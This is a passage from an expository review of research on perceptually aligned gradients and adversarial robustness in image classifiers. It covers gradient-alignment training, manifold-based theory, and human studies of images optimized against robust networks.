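The fourth comes from a diffusion model. Such a model estimates the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more probable, called the score. Ganz and colleagues trained one that could estimate the score both for a given class and without a class. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two is the direction that makes the class more probable given the picture:

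$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) - \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$$

In this formula, $x_t$ is the picture with noise of level *t* added. With very little noise, the two scores are almost identical and people can't interpret their difference. With too much, the difference no longer relates to the picture. The chosen level is in between.

### Accuracy with and without adversarial training

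The robustness results below come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. Including it matters because training that manipulates gradients can make gradient-based attacks fail without making the classifier robust. Each cell gives accuracy in percent on clean images, under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, and under an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 (4/255 for STL). STL has ten classes and only 5,000 training images, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes.

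| Dataset and network | Standard | Class-average references | Diffusion references | Adversarial training, L2 | Adversarial training, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.6 / 0 / 0 | 81.4 / 47.3 / 11.2 | 78.6 / 55.4 / 24.0 | 86.8 / 60.8 / 19.6 | 82.5 / 56.6 / 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 80.5 / 0.9 / 0 | 79.0 / 13.7 / 0.2 | 85.8 / 61.0 / 22.1 | 72.8 / 43.0 / 8.1 | 62.2 / 42.8 / 24.6 |
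| STL, ResNet-18 | 82.6 / 0 / 0 | 70.7 / 58.9 / 33.7 | 74.8 / 66.0 / 43.5 | 55.0 / 46.0 / 23.3 | 54.9 / 46.3 / 28.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 74.4 / 0 / 0 | 58.9 / 19.9 / 2.8 | 55.9 / 29.3 / 8.2 | 58.1 / 30.5 / 8.0 | 52.9 / 26.3 / 14.6 |

Every network in the table was more robust with gradient alignment than with standard training, and diffusion references worked better than class averages. The gains with class averages were much smaller on the transformer than on ResNet-18. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, diffusion references raised accuracy under L2 attack from 2.4% to 25.2%, but accuracy under L-infinity attack rose only from 0 to 5.5%.

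With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training did better than alignment against the kind of attack it had trained on. On STL, where adversarially trained networks classified only 55% of clean pictures correctly, alignment did better with both kinds of reference. On the transformer, alignment with diffusion references did better on clean pictures and under L2 attack, but its accuracy under L-infinity attack was 22.1%, slightly below the 24.6% of L-infinity adversarial training. Alignment with class averages did much worse than adversarial training on the transformer under both attacks. Ganz and colleagues note that adversarial training needs a lot of data and works poorly on transformers trained from scratch. Their results under those conditions show that alignment can cope better with them, but not that it would beat adversarial training that was working well.

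Alignment also gave higher accuracy than adversarial training when the L2 attack budget doubled to 1. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 trained with diffusion references had 30.4% accuracy, compared with 18.8% for L2 adversarial training and 25.3% for L-infinity adversarial training. When the L-infinity budget doubled, however, its accuracy was only 1.9%, compared with 8.0% for L-infinity adversarial training.

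Adding the alignment term to adversarial training improved accuracy modestly against the type of attack used in training and more against the other type. With L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points under L2 attack and 3.9 under L-infinity attack, but fell by 1.3 points on clean images. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training used here with L-infinity attacks, accuracy rose by 2.2 points under L-infinity attack, 5.3 under L2 attack and 1.6 on clean images.

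### Whether the loss is robust training in another form

Small attacks exploit the input gradient, so a loss that constrains the gradient might simply be another way to train for robustness. If so, the experiment would show only that robust training produces robust classifiers. Ganz and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and reply that their classifier never trains on a perturbed picture. They also distinguish their loss from earlier methods that gain robustness by penalizing the size of the gradient, since their loss uses the cosine, which depends only on the gradient's direction. To avoid circularity, they also reject teaching a classifier to copy the gradients of a robust one, because that relies on adversarial training indirectly.

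The reply is correct about the procedure, but robustness also depends on the gradient's direction. If a linear classifier decides by the sign of $w\cdot x + b$, an input's distance from the decision boundary is $|w\cdot x + b|/\|w\|$. Scaling *w* and *b* by the same positive factor leaves this distance unchanged, so making the gradient *w* smaller doesn't by itself make the classifier more robust. Turning *w* to a better direction can, because it can move the boundary farther from the data.

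Ganz and colleagues found the same thing in a small neural network trained on two-dimensional data. The points lay along a straight line, in clusters that alternated between two classes. Networks trained with and without alignment both classified every clean test point correctly. The standard network's boundary ran close beside the line, so a short sideways step changed its answer, and its accuracy under attack was 0%. The aligned network was trained with nearest-neighbour references, which always point along the line, and its accuracy under attack was 75.5%. Its loss directly trained it to ignore the sideways steps that the attack had exploited.

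A further problem with diffusion references is that copying them comes close to copying the gradients of a noise-robust classifier, although no such classifier was trained to produce them. The direction $\nabla \log p(y\mid x_t)$ is the input gradient that an ideal classifier of noisy pictures would have, and Kaur and colleagues' base network was trained to classify noisy pictures. Class-average references avoid this problem, and a ResNet-18 trained with them still reached 47.3% accuracy under L2 attack.

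The experiments therefore support the claim that training a classifier's gradients to point towards other classes can make it more robust. They don't show that robustness came from the gradients being recognizable to people. To test that, one would have to compare recognizable references with references that constrain the gradient equally strongly but mean nothing to a person.

Noack and colleagues had already run a partial version of this test. Their loss rewarded alignment with a target map and penalized the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, under an L-infinity attack of 4/255, a standard network kept 0.7% accuracy. Training with maps from an adversarially trained network raised this to 46.6%, and training with the same maps after randomly shuffling their pixels raised it to 29.2%. More than half of the gain therefore remained when the targets were meaningless, probably because the loss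 still penalized gradient size. Meaningful targets did add something, though. In a separate experiment on handwritten digits, more shuffling lowered robust accuracy even though the gradients also became smaller. However, the useful maps came from a robust network, so the method relied indirectly on adversarial training, which Ganz and colleagues wanted to avoid.

In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained an ImageNet transformer to align its class gradients with the edges in each picture. They computed the edges from local changes in pixel values, so the reference did not depend on a robust network. Under an L-infinity attack of 4/255, the model kept 35.0% accuracy, compared with 0% for standard training and 56.1% for adversarial training. They take this as evidence that perceptual similarity causes robustness. But the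 edge map is the same for every class, so it contains no information about what a particular class looks like. If perceptual similarity did cause the gain, it was similarity in the sense of looking meaningful rather than resembling a particular class.

*DeepDefense* (2025) goes further and aligns the loss gradient with the image itself, arguing that small changes perpendicular to the image then have no first-order effect on the loss. This argument doesn't require the gradient to show features of another class.

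The degree of alignment also does not predict robustness across training methods. Ganz and colleagues found that a larger λ produced both clearer class features and more robustness, but they varied only one method. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured how closely gradient strength matched edge strength at each pixel. The correlation was −0.45 for standard training, 0.56 for adversarial training and 0.61 for edge alignment, but the edge-aligned network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one. A network trained only to have small gradients on clean images also reached 0.56 and kept 51.6% accuracy under attack.

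This last result contradicts Ganz and colleagues' remark that work on penalizing gradient size had not shown perceptually aligned gradients. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had also reported that such a penalty made gradients more interpretable, and in its user study the adversarial examples looked more like a real change of class.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried aligning only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges. The resulting maps looked like the pictures, but the sign of the gradient flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. Many published gradient maps show only absolute values, so a clear map can come from a classifier that is still easy to fool.

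## Why the gradients of robust classifiers show real image features

Adversarial training, training with noise, and penalties on gradient size all produce recognizable gradients, although none of them specifies what a class looks like. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju proposes a common cause. Natural images fill only a thin part of the space of pixel arrays, and the paper argues that robust training makes a classifier insensitive to changes that lead out of that part. Its gradients then mostly show changes that turn one natural image into another.

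### The data manifold and the signal manifold

Almost every array of 3,072 pixel values looks like static rather than a photograph. Researchers therefore commonly assume that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the pixel space. Only a limited set of small changes to a photograph, such as a change in lighting or a slight turn of an animal's head, produces another natural picture. The directions of these changes form the tangent space at that photograph. Directions perpendicular to the tangent space are off-manifold, and a step along them adds something that natural pictures don't contain.

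*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) gives a rough idea of how thin this part is. In CIFAR-10, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance between pictures, and 216 for 95%. These figures describe a flat approximation to a curved surface, and the remaining 5% may include real detail as well as noise.

Much of what varies between natural images has nothing to do with their class. Srinivas and colleagues therefore split each image into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the smallest set of pixels that leaves the rest of the image statistically independent of the label, and the distractor is the rest. If cats and dogs appear against the same variety of backgrounds, the animal is the signal and the background is the distractor. The signal manifold is the narrower surface along which only the signal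 changes.

This definition is statistical and does not depend on what people consider relevant. The blue sky that the horse-and-zebra classifier appeared to rely on counts as signal if it appears with horses more often than with zebras. Srinivas and colleagues also point out that some datasets have no distractor. In ordinary MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on a blank background, the whole digit carries class information. In a large collection of very different classes, the backgrounds carry some too.

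### Insensitivity and gradient direction

Their main theorem connects a classifier's response to noise with the direction of its gradient. Let *f* be one output of the classifier, *g* its input gradient at a picture *x*, and *u* random noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. For small noise, $f(x+u)-f(x)\approx g\cdot u$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]\;\approx\; g^{\top}\,\mathbb{E}[uu^{\top}]\,g \;=\; \sigma^2\|g\|^2$$

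The last step uses the fact that the noise values are independent and each has variance σ². Now let *P* be the projection onto the tangent space, and keep only the off-manifold part of the noise, $u_{\text{off}}=(I-P)u$. Since $g\cdot(I-P)u$ equals $(I-P)g\cdot u$, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2\|(I-P)g\|^2$. Dividing one result by the other gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\|(I-P)g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\qquad(\sigma\to 0)$$

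The left side is the share of the classifier's response to noise that comes from off-manifold changes. The right side is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A classifier therefore ignores off-manifold noise exactly when its gradients lie along the manifold. The theorem doesn't explain why a classifier would have either property.

A random gradient would score badly on this measure because it would point mostly off the manifold. If the manifold has 128 dimensions in a space of 3,072 pixel values, about 96% of a random gradient's squared length points off it.

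Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, had already measured the fraction of a gradient's length that lies in the tangent space of the image manifold. To know that space exactly, they trained classifiers on digits they had generated from ten underlying variables. The fraction would be about 0.1 for a random direction. It averaged 0.31 for the gradients of a standard classifier and 0.68 for those of an adversarially trained one. Even for the latter, only about half of the squared length lies along the manifold, so the alignment is far from complete.

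In 580 of 600 comparisons, participants judged the tangent part of a gradient map to be more structured than the perpendicular part. But Bordt and colleagues add that a random tangent direction also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the classifier's decision. Lying along the manifold is necessary but not sufficient for a gradient to be meaningful.

### The best possible classifier

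Srinivas and colleagues next ask what the gradients of an ideal classifier would look like. A Bayes-optimal classifier knows how probable each picture is within each class and computes the class probabilities from that. If the classes are equally common, its gradient is

$$\nabla_x\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla_x\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x\log p(x\mid j)$$

Each gradient on the right lies along the data manifold, so their combination does too. The distractor is independent of the class, so its part of each gradient is the same vector *d*. Since the probabilities sum to one, the distractor part of the result is *d* − *d* = 0. The gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier therefore lie on the signal manifold, which is the second theorem. By the first theorem, such a classifier is also insensitive to small changes off the signal manifold.

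Pictures off the manifold have zero probability in every class, so Bayes' rule doesn't define their class probabilities and the proof needs an extra assumption. Srinivas and colleagues assume the data has a little noise added, as in diffusion models, which gives every pixel array some probability.

Other classifiers can be just as accurate on real images but behave badly elsewhere. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that a Bayes-optimal classifier can have adversarial examples when the data don't fill the input space. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) gives an example in which only a few coordinates vary. Any linear classifier with the right weights on those coordinates is optimal, whatever its weights on the others, and ordinary gradient descent can end at one that is easy to attack. Bordt and colleagues construct a problem on which a network with perfect test accuracy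 has gradients along the data manifold for about half of the inputs and perpendicular to it for the rest.

Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) analyses classes that follow normal distributions on a low-dimensional manifold, and finds that the Bayes-optimal classifier also performs best under attack. A classifier can therefore have both high accuracy and aligned gradients, but selecting such a classifier requires a criterion other than accuracy.

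The connection to human perception is also an assumption. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold. The weak coordinates in the toy problem are a counterexample to any general version of this hypothesis. They belong to the signal, so the optimal classifier's gradient includes all 900 of them, but a person would see that gradient as noise. The off-manifold explanation fits photographs only to the extent that the noise in a standard classifier's gradients comes from directions in which the data never vary, rather than from faint patterns that predict the class.

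### Why a uniform penalty acts mainly off the manifold

Robust training treats all directions alike. A penalty on gradient length, for example, doesn't distinguish tangent directions from perpendicular ones. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the distinction comes from the classification loss that accompanies the penalty. Because the two parts of the gradient are perpendicular, the objective splits into

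$$\underbrace{\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{on}}f(x)\|^2}_{\text{on the manifold}}\;+\;\underbrace{\lambda\|\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\|^2}_{\text{off the manifold}}$$

The training pictures all lie on the manifold. To classify them, the network's output has to change from one class to another along the manifold, so shrinking the on-manifold gradient eventually reduces accuracy. The off-manifold gradient doesn't help classify the training pictures, so training can shrink it without reducing accuracy on them. This argument assumes that a network can adjust the two parts separately, which is only roughly true of real networks.

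Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer network whose data lie in a flat subspace. Each training update adds a combination of training inputs to a neuron's weights, so it never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace. That part keeps its random initial values, which appear in the network's gradient. When there are many more perpendicular dimensions than neurons, a small change to the input in a single direction can flip the network's answer for any data point.

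An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights removes this leftover part. Each step multiplies it by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty, while the classification loss keeps rebuilding the part of the weights inside the subspace. If ηλ is 0.0001, 50,000 steps reduce the leftover part to less than 1% of its original size. The proof covers only flat subspaces and networks in which only the first layer learns, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem.

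Adversarial training and training with noise behave like gradient penalties when the perturbations are small. The worst-case perturbation of L2 length ε raises the loss by about ε times the length of the loss gradient, so training on that perturbation penalizes the gradient's length. Srinivas and colleagues cite the result that training with many samples of slight noise is equivalent to penalizing the squared gradient length. Neither approximation is guaranteed to hold for the larger perturbations used in practice.

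Kim and colleagues proposed a geometric version of the explanation in 2019. They conjectured that a standard classifier's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary, so the shortest path across it leaves the data manifold, and that adversarial training removes this tilt. They tested part of this conjecture by passing adversarial examples through an image generator trained on MNIST, on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10, and measuring how much each example changed. Adversarial examples for robust networks changed less, which suggests that they lay closer to the manifold. Training with stronger attacks reduced the distance further.

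### Measuring sensitivity on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four robust objectives, each at many strengths.

| Method | What training minimizes |
|---|---|
| Gradient-norm penalty | Loss on the clean picture, plus λ times the squared length of the input gradient |
| Smoothness penalty | Loss on the clean picture, plus λ times the squared change in output under random noise |
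| Randomized smoothing | Loss on pictures with random noise added |
| Adversarial training | Loss on the worst picture that PGD finds within an L2 budget |

To find the tangent directions, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from the list. The list had 128 numbers, and changing each one slightly shifts the reconstruction in one direction in pixel space, which gives 128 tangent directions at each picture. They projected random noise onto either these directions or the perpendicular ones, scaled it to a fixed length, added it to the picture, and measured how much the classifier's output changed.

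With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As the robust objective became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell steadily while on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. Beyond some strength, on-manifold sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. The different objectives all produced this pattern, which is better evidence for a common cause than a result from adversarial training alone.

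The comparison uses on-manifold and off-manifold noise of equal length, which makes the test easier to pass than the theorem might suggest. There are 23 times as many off-manifold directions as tangent ones, so if a network responded equally to both kinds of noise, about 96% of its gradient's squared length would still point off the manifold. For that share to fall to half, the squared response to on-manifold noise would have to be 23 times the squared response to off-manifold noise. A network can therefore be more sensitive to on-manifold noise while its gradients still point mostly off the manifold.

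The result for standard networks also seems to conflict with earlier measurements. Bordt and colleagues found that a standard classifier's gradients were more aligned with the manifold than random directions were on all six of their datasets, including CIFAR-10, which implies that the classifier is more sensitive on the manifold than off it. However, they trained on images reconstructed by an autoencoder, and they measured gradients instead of responses to noise of a fixed size. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

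### Comparing gradients with a diffusion model

Srinivas and colleagues measured perceptual alignment as the LPIPS similarity between each classifier's input gradient and a diffusion model's score, the gradient of the log-density of images. They used the score as the reference because nobody has a Bayes-optimal image classifier. The diffusion model is a denoiser *D*, so its score is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. They chose σ by how good the score looked, before running the comparison.

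On CIFAR-10, the similarity between the classifiers' gradients and the score rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then fell. The experiments on full-size ImageNet used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had already trained adversarially, with the score estimated from images shrunk to 64 × 64. The more robust of these networks also had gradients more like the score. Other networks were newly trained on 64 × 64 ImageNet images, and both similarity and accuracy declined in those trained with very large perturbation budgets.

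The experiment matches the theory only partly. The second theorem concerns gradients of class probabilities, while the experiment uses gradients of logits, which can change without affecting any probability. Most of the CIFAR-10 results compare the sum of the gradients of all ten classes with the score of a model that ignores class. A match there shows that the gradients resemble image structure in general. Comparing single-class gradients with a class-conditional score gave the same pattern, but that score also covers the background, which a Bayes-optimal gradient should ignore. The argument that logits should resemble a log-density depends on interpreting the classifier as an energy-based model.

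### A digit and a distracting letter

To test the signal manifold separately, Srinivas and colleagues needed pictures in which they knew which part carried the class. They made pictures of 56 × 28 pixels, each containing an MNIST digit as the signal and the letter "A" as the distractor, with the letter placed at random above or below the digit. They added noise to either the digit or the letter and compared how much a ResNet-18's output changed.

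The standard network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. This difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network, and its gradients were perceptually aligned.

The dataset that inspired this one, from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), paired each digit with a meaningless square patch. Standard networks had large gradients on both the digit and the patch, while robust networks had large gradients only on the digit. The paper attributes the result for standard networks to leakage between examples. A digit can appear in either half of a picture, so the network's gradient is large in both halves, even when one of them holds only the patch.

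Both experiments are easy cases for the theory. The distractor varies only in position, whereas the backgrounds of photographs vary widely and often correlate with the class. The tests show that robust training can suppress an irrelevant region, but not that it would suppress a misleading one, such as the blue sky in the horse photographs.

### Three regimes of robustness

From the CIFAR-10 curves, Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

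| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Still high | Roughly unchanged | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned | Low | Roughly unchanged | High | Most similar to the score |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Less similar to the score |

The split objective explains the order. At first, robust training can reduce sensitivity off the manifold without harming classification. Once little off-manifold sensitivity remains, a stronger penalty has to reduce sensitivity to the changes that separate one class from another. Accuracy then falls because the classifier responds less to those changes, and alignment falls because the gradient consists of the same responses and so shows less of what distinguishes the class. In terms of the first theorem, if the on-manifold part of the gradient shrinks faster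 than the remaining off-manifold part, a larger share of the gradient points off the manifold again.

The boundaries between regimes are gradual. On CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues found no range of adversarial training that improved the gradients without lowering accuracy. Networks with lower test accuracy nearly always had gradients that were better at identifying the pixels that mattered. The peak in the new results is defined by LPIPS, and human observers may prefer a different training budget.

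Srinivas and colleagues conclude that standard robustness benchmarks measure the wrong thing when they ignore the difference between on- and off-manifold changes. A classifier should not be more robust than the Bayes-optimal one, because some changes to a picture alter its true class. This limit is hard to apply because nobody knows how robust the Bayes-optimal classifier for photographs is.

They acknowledge two main limitations. They have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and they rely on the argument from the split objective and on experiments. The diffusion model's score is also an imperfect substitute for the gradients of a Bayes-optimal classifier. In addition, the first theorem is exact only as the noise shrinks to zero. Extending it to larger noise requires assumptions about how sharply the manifold curves, and they expect image manifolds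 to be fairly smooth.

### Inputs far from real images

Srinivas and colleagues measured sensitivity around real images, while image synthesis moves far from its starting point. The reasoning below extends their results to synthesis, so it is inference that goes beyond what they tested.

The theorem applies at a point on the manifold, but the ImageNet searches started from seeds that are not natural images. The searches could also move about 13 times as far as the perturbation budget of 3 used in training, into regions where training had barely constrained the gradients.

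A small step along a perfectly aligned gradient stays close to the manifold, because a smooth surface curves only slightly away from its tangent over a short distance. Real gradients are only partly aligned. In the robust digit classifier that Bordt and colleagues measured, roughly 0.7 of the gradient's length pointed off the manifold. Even if that figure were only 0.1, a search of 60 steps of length 1 could drift 6 off the manifold, twice the training budget, if the errors all pointed the same way. If they pointed in unrelated directions, the drift would be about 0.8.

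Off-manifold robustness doesn't correct this drift. A classifier with this robustness gives nearly the same output for a photograph with or without off-manifold changes, so following its gradient won't remove them. In contrast, a diffusion model's score points from a noisy picture back towards natural images.

An aligned gradient also doesn't show when to stop optimizing. In Barratt and Sharma's one-dimensional example, every point lies on the manifold, yet the Bayes-optimal classifier's confidence keeps rising beyond the data. Staying among natural images doesn't rule out adversarial examples either. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that found such examples on the manifold, and argue that searches through an image generator often end at them.

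However, a search that turns a bird into a ship may end near real ships, where training also constrained the classifier. If robust training at both ends also shapes the region between them, the gradients could remain useful over distances much larger than the training budget. This would explain why large searches so often work, but it wouldn't apply to regions with no training images nearby. Salvatore and colleagues define the set of inputs that a network confidently accepts as a class over the whole pixel space, and most of that space is far from any photograph.

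Measuring sensitivity at every step of a search, instead of only at real pictures, would show how many steps the alignment lasts. This would work only for the early steps, however, because an autoencoder trained on photographs gives meaningful tangent directions only near photographs.

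## What people see in images optimized against robust networks

Most of the evidence so far that optimized pictures look like their target class comes from the researchers who made them. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed such pictures to 119 people recruited online and recorded which category each person named.

Gaziv and colleagues approached robust networks from neuroscience. Some artificial neural networks (ANNs) trained to recognize objects predict activity in the primate visual cortex fairly well. However, adversarial examples fool standard networks but not people, which is evidence against these networks as models of human vision. They asked whether robust networks had removed this difference. If so, the perturbations that still change a robust network's answer should change people's answers too.

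### The experiment

They optimized pictures against four ResNet-50 networks, which they call guide models. One had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The starting photographs came from Restricted ImageNet and showed nine kinds of animal: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect.

From each photograph, they ran one untargeted PGD search to move it away from its own category (the disruption experiment) and eight targeted searches, one towards each of the other categories. The main results use L2 budgets of up to 30, ten times the training budget of the guide that worked best.

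A budget of 30, spread evenly, changes each pixel value by about 20 levels on the 0–255 scale. For comparison, two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart, and the largest possible distance between two images of this size is 388. Gaziv and colleagues chose a limit of 30 because random noise of that magnitude hardly affects people. In the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people's error rate is 11.6% on clean photographs and 13.4% with the noise, a difference smaller than the uncertainty of either figure.

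Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, then nine buttons in random positions. They had unlimited time to press one. A session mixed 100 experimental pictures with ten unaltered photographs and ten catch trials showing a plain circle or triangle. Mistakes on the catch trials gave an estimate of each person's lapse rate γ, the share of trials on which that person answered at random. Gaziv and colleagues then corrected the observed share of answers $p'$ for each category:

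$$p = \frac{p' - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

Correcting for the average lapse rate of 4.9% would only raise an observed 58% to 60%. Some pictures had answers from only two people, so the results are averages over many pictures and don't show how consistently people see any particular one.

Each perturbed picture also went to a surrogate network with the same design and training as the guide but a different random initialization. Nobody can compute gradients through the human visual system, so the fair comparison for people is a network that the search could not use either.

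### How often people changed their answers

At a budget of 30, with the guide trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers in the disruption experiment no longer named the original category. In the targeted experiment, about 60% named the chosen category, compared with 11% expected from random guessing. Pictures optimized against the standard network had almost no effect on people. Gaziv and colleagues also blended the starting photograph with a random photograph of the target category, scaling the change to the same budget, but this didn't raise the share of people who named the target.

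People were still less sensitive than the networks, needing roughly twice the perturbation that the robust surrogate needed for the same disruption. Between those two sizes, the classifier has often changed its answer and most people have not, so a human check would still catch many of the errors.

The targeted effect also persisted when the starting images changed. With the budget still at 30, 60% of answers named the target when the search started from photographs in the dataset, 51% when it started from photographs of the same nine animals from other sources, 55% from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% from uniform random noise. However, Gaziv and colleagues note that searches from noise often failed to produce convincing images for some target classes.

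In another test they aimed at nine animals outside the original list, including koala, octopus and zebra. The guide classifier had no output for these categories, so they averaged its internal activations over 60 photographs of each animal and adjusted the picture until the picture's activations were close to that average. People still tended to choose the intended animal, though less often than in the main experiment. Targets that combined two categories, such as frog and bird, often split people's answers between the two. Combinations of three were much harder to achieve within the same budget.

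### What a forced choice can credit

The 90% figure from the disruption experiment shows that the search removed or overrode the original animal, but not that people saw a different one. A completely unrecognizable picture would give nearly the same result, because a person who sees nothing in it and presses one of nine buttons at random misses the original category eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time.

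The targeted experiment is better evidence, and random guessing explains little of the score. If some people recognized the target and the rest guessed evenly among the nine buttons, 55% would have to recognize it to produce a score of 60%. Informed guessing is a more serious problem, because someone who sees a murky green shape and has to choose from nine animals may well press "frog" without thinking the picture shows a frog. This could explain why noise gave both the highest score and some of the least convincing pictures. A noise image contains no other animal, so even a faint hint of the target can decide the answer.

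Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people meaningless-looking patterns that networks confidently classify as objects, and found that people could often pick the network's label from a list. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data. In the version with 48 possible labels, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance, but the average participant chose the network's label for only about 10% of the pictures, and none of the 335 participants did so for half of them.

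Dujmović and colleagues asked people to choose among four labels for each picture, one of which was the network's. When the other three labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the other three shared the picture's superficial features, that fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. In that condition, for example, the alternatives for a fluorescent orange curve that the network labeled a volcano were lighter, missile and table lamp.

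Those patterns came from searches against standard networks, so the result doesn't carry over directly to robust ones. Gaziv and colleagues also report the average share of answers, the more informative of the two measures. But their nine categories include few close competitors for any given target. For example, a hint of claws is enough to tell a crab from a dog. Nobody repeated the targeted experiment with options chosen to share the target's colours and textures, such as several kinds of bird.

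Other protocols let people express doubt. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, included a "cannot tell" button and, as a control, random noise of the same length, although only five people took part in his pilot. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a check on 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled a strong robust classifier. Three members of the research group labelled each attacked picture and its clean version, and marked their confidence as low when the label was very hard to work out. Either option would make a targeted score easier to interpret, because it would separate people who saw a bird from people who chose "bird" only because no other label seemed better.

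### Training budgets and human recognition

A guide's robustness affected how well it steered people's answers. In the targeted experiment, the networks trained with budgets of 3 and 10 both worked well, and the one trained with a budget of 1 was much weaker. Gaziv and colleagues also compared the smallest search budget each guide needed for people to name the target more than 10% of the time. The guide trained with a budget of 3 needed the least, followed by those trained with 10 and then 1. The standard network never reached the threshold.

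That 10% threshold is slightly below the 11% expected from random guessing, but reaching it is still a real, though small, change in what people report. People looking at clean photographs named the wrong animal 11.6% of the time, an average of about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong categories.

In the disruption experiment, images optimized against the network trained with a budget of 10 changed fewer answers at each search budget than images optimized against the one trained with 3. This fits the regime of excessive robustness that Srinivas and colleagues describe. The experiment included only three robust networks, so it can only place the best training budget between 1 and 10. The best value would probably differ for other image sizes and datasets.

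The distance used in training also mattered. Gaziv and colleagues found that searches with L2 and L-infinity limits produced similar pictures, with the L2 ones slightly cleaner, but searches against networks *trained* with an L-infinity limit had a much weaker targeted effect. The supplement shows this in example pictures and gives no human answer rates. The L-infinity training budget in those examples, 4/255, allows perturbations with an L2 length of up to 6.1. This is between the L2 budgets of 3 and 10 that worked well, so smaller training perturbations probably don't explain the weaker effect. The result is consistent with the poor translations that Santurkar and colleagues got from their L-infinity-trained horse-and-zebra classifier.

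### Whether the classifier follows people or people can be moved

The results have two possible explanations. Robust training may have moved the classifier's boundaries close to the points where people stop seeing, for example, a dog and start seeing a bird, so people name the target because the optimized image looks like it. Alternatively, human perception may have weak points of its own that the robust classifier is good at finding. Gaziv and colleagues lean towards the second explanation when they describe "wormholes", small changes that lead from one perceived category to a very different one.

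Much depends on whether a length of 30 counts as small. It is less than a quarter of the distance between two typical photographs, and people ignore random noise of that length. That doesn't mean we should expect them to ignore an optimized perturbation of the same length. Random noise of length 30 spreads over 150,528 values, so its component along any one pattern is typically about 0.08. An optimized perturbation can put its whole length into patterns that matter, several hundred times as much. It can also concentrate on a fifth of the picture and move each value there by 17% of its range, which is enough to make clearly visible marks.

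If the second reading means that a quick glance misled people, a longer look should have reduced the disruption. In a follow-up at a budget of 20, disruption rates were about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds. This counts against the effect depending on brief viewing, though 800 milliseconds is still short, and nobody asked participants to describe the picture or compare it with the original.

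There is independent evidence that smaller changes can influence people's judgments. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made two perturbed versions of a photograph, each intended to make a set of image classifiers assign it to a different wrong category. They showed people the two versions side by side with no time limit and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the photograph showed an omelette. When no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255, people chose the version perturbed towards the category in question on 52% of trials, where chance is 50%. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that version on 85.3% of trials.

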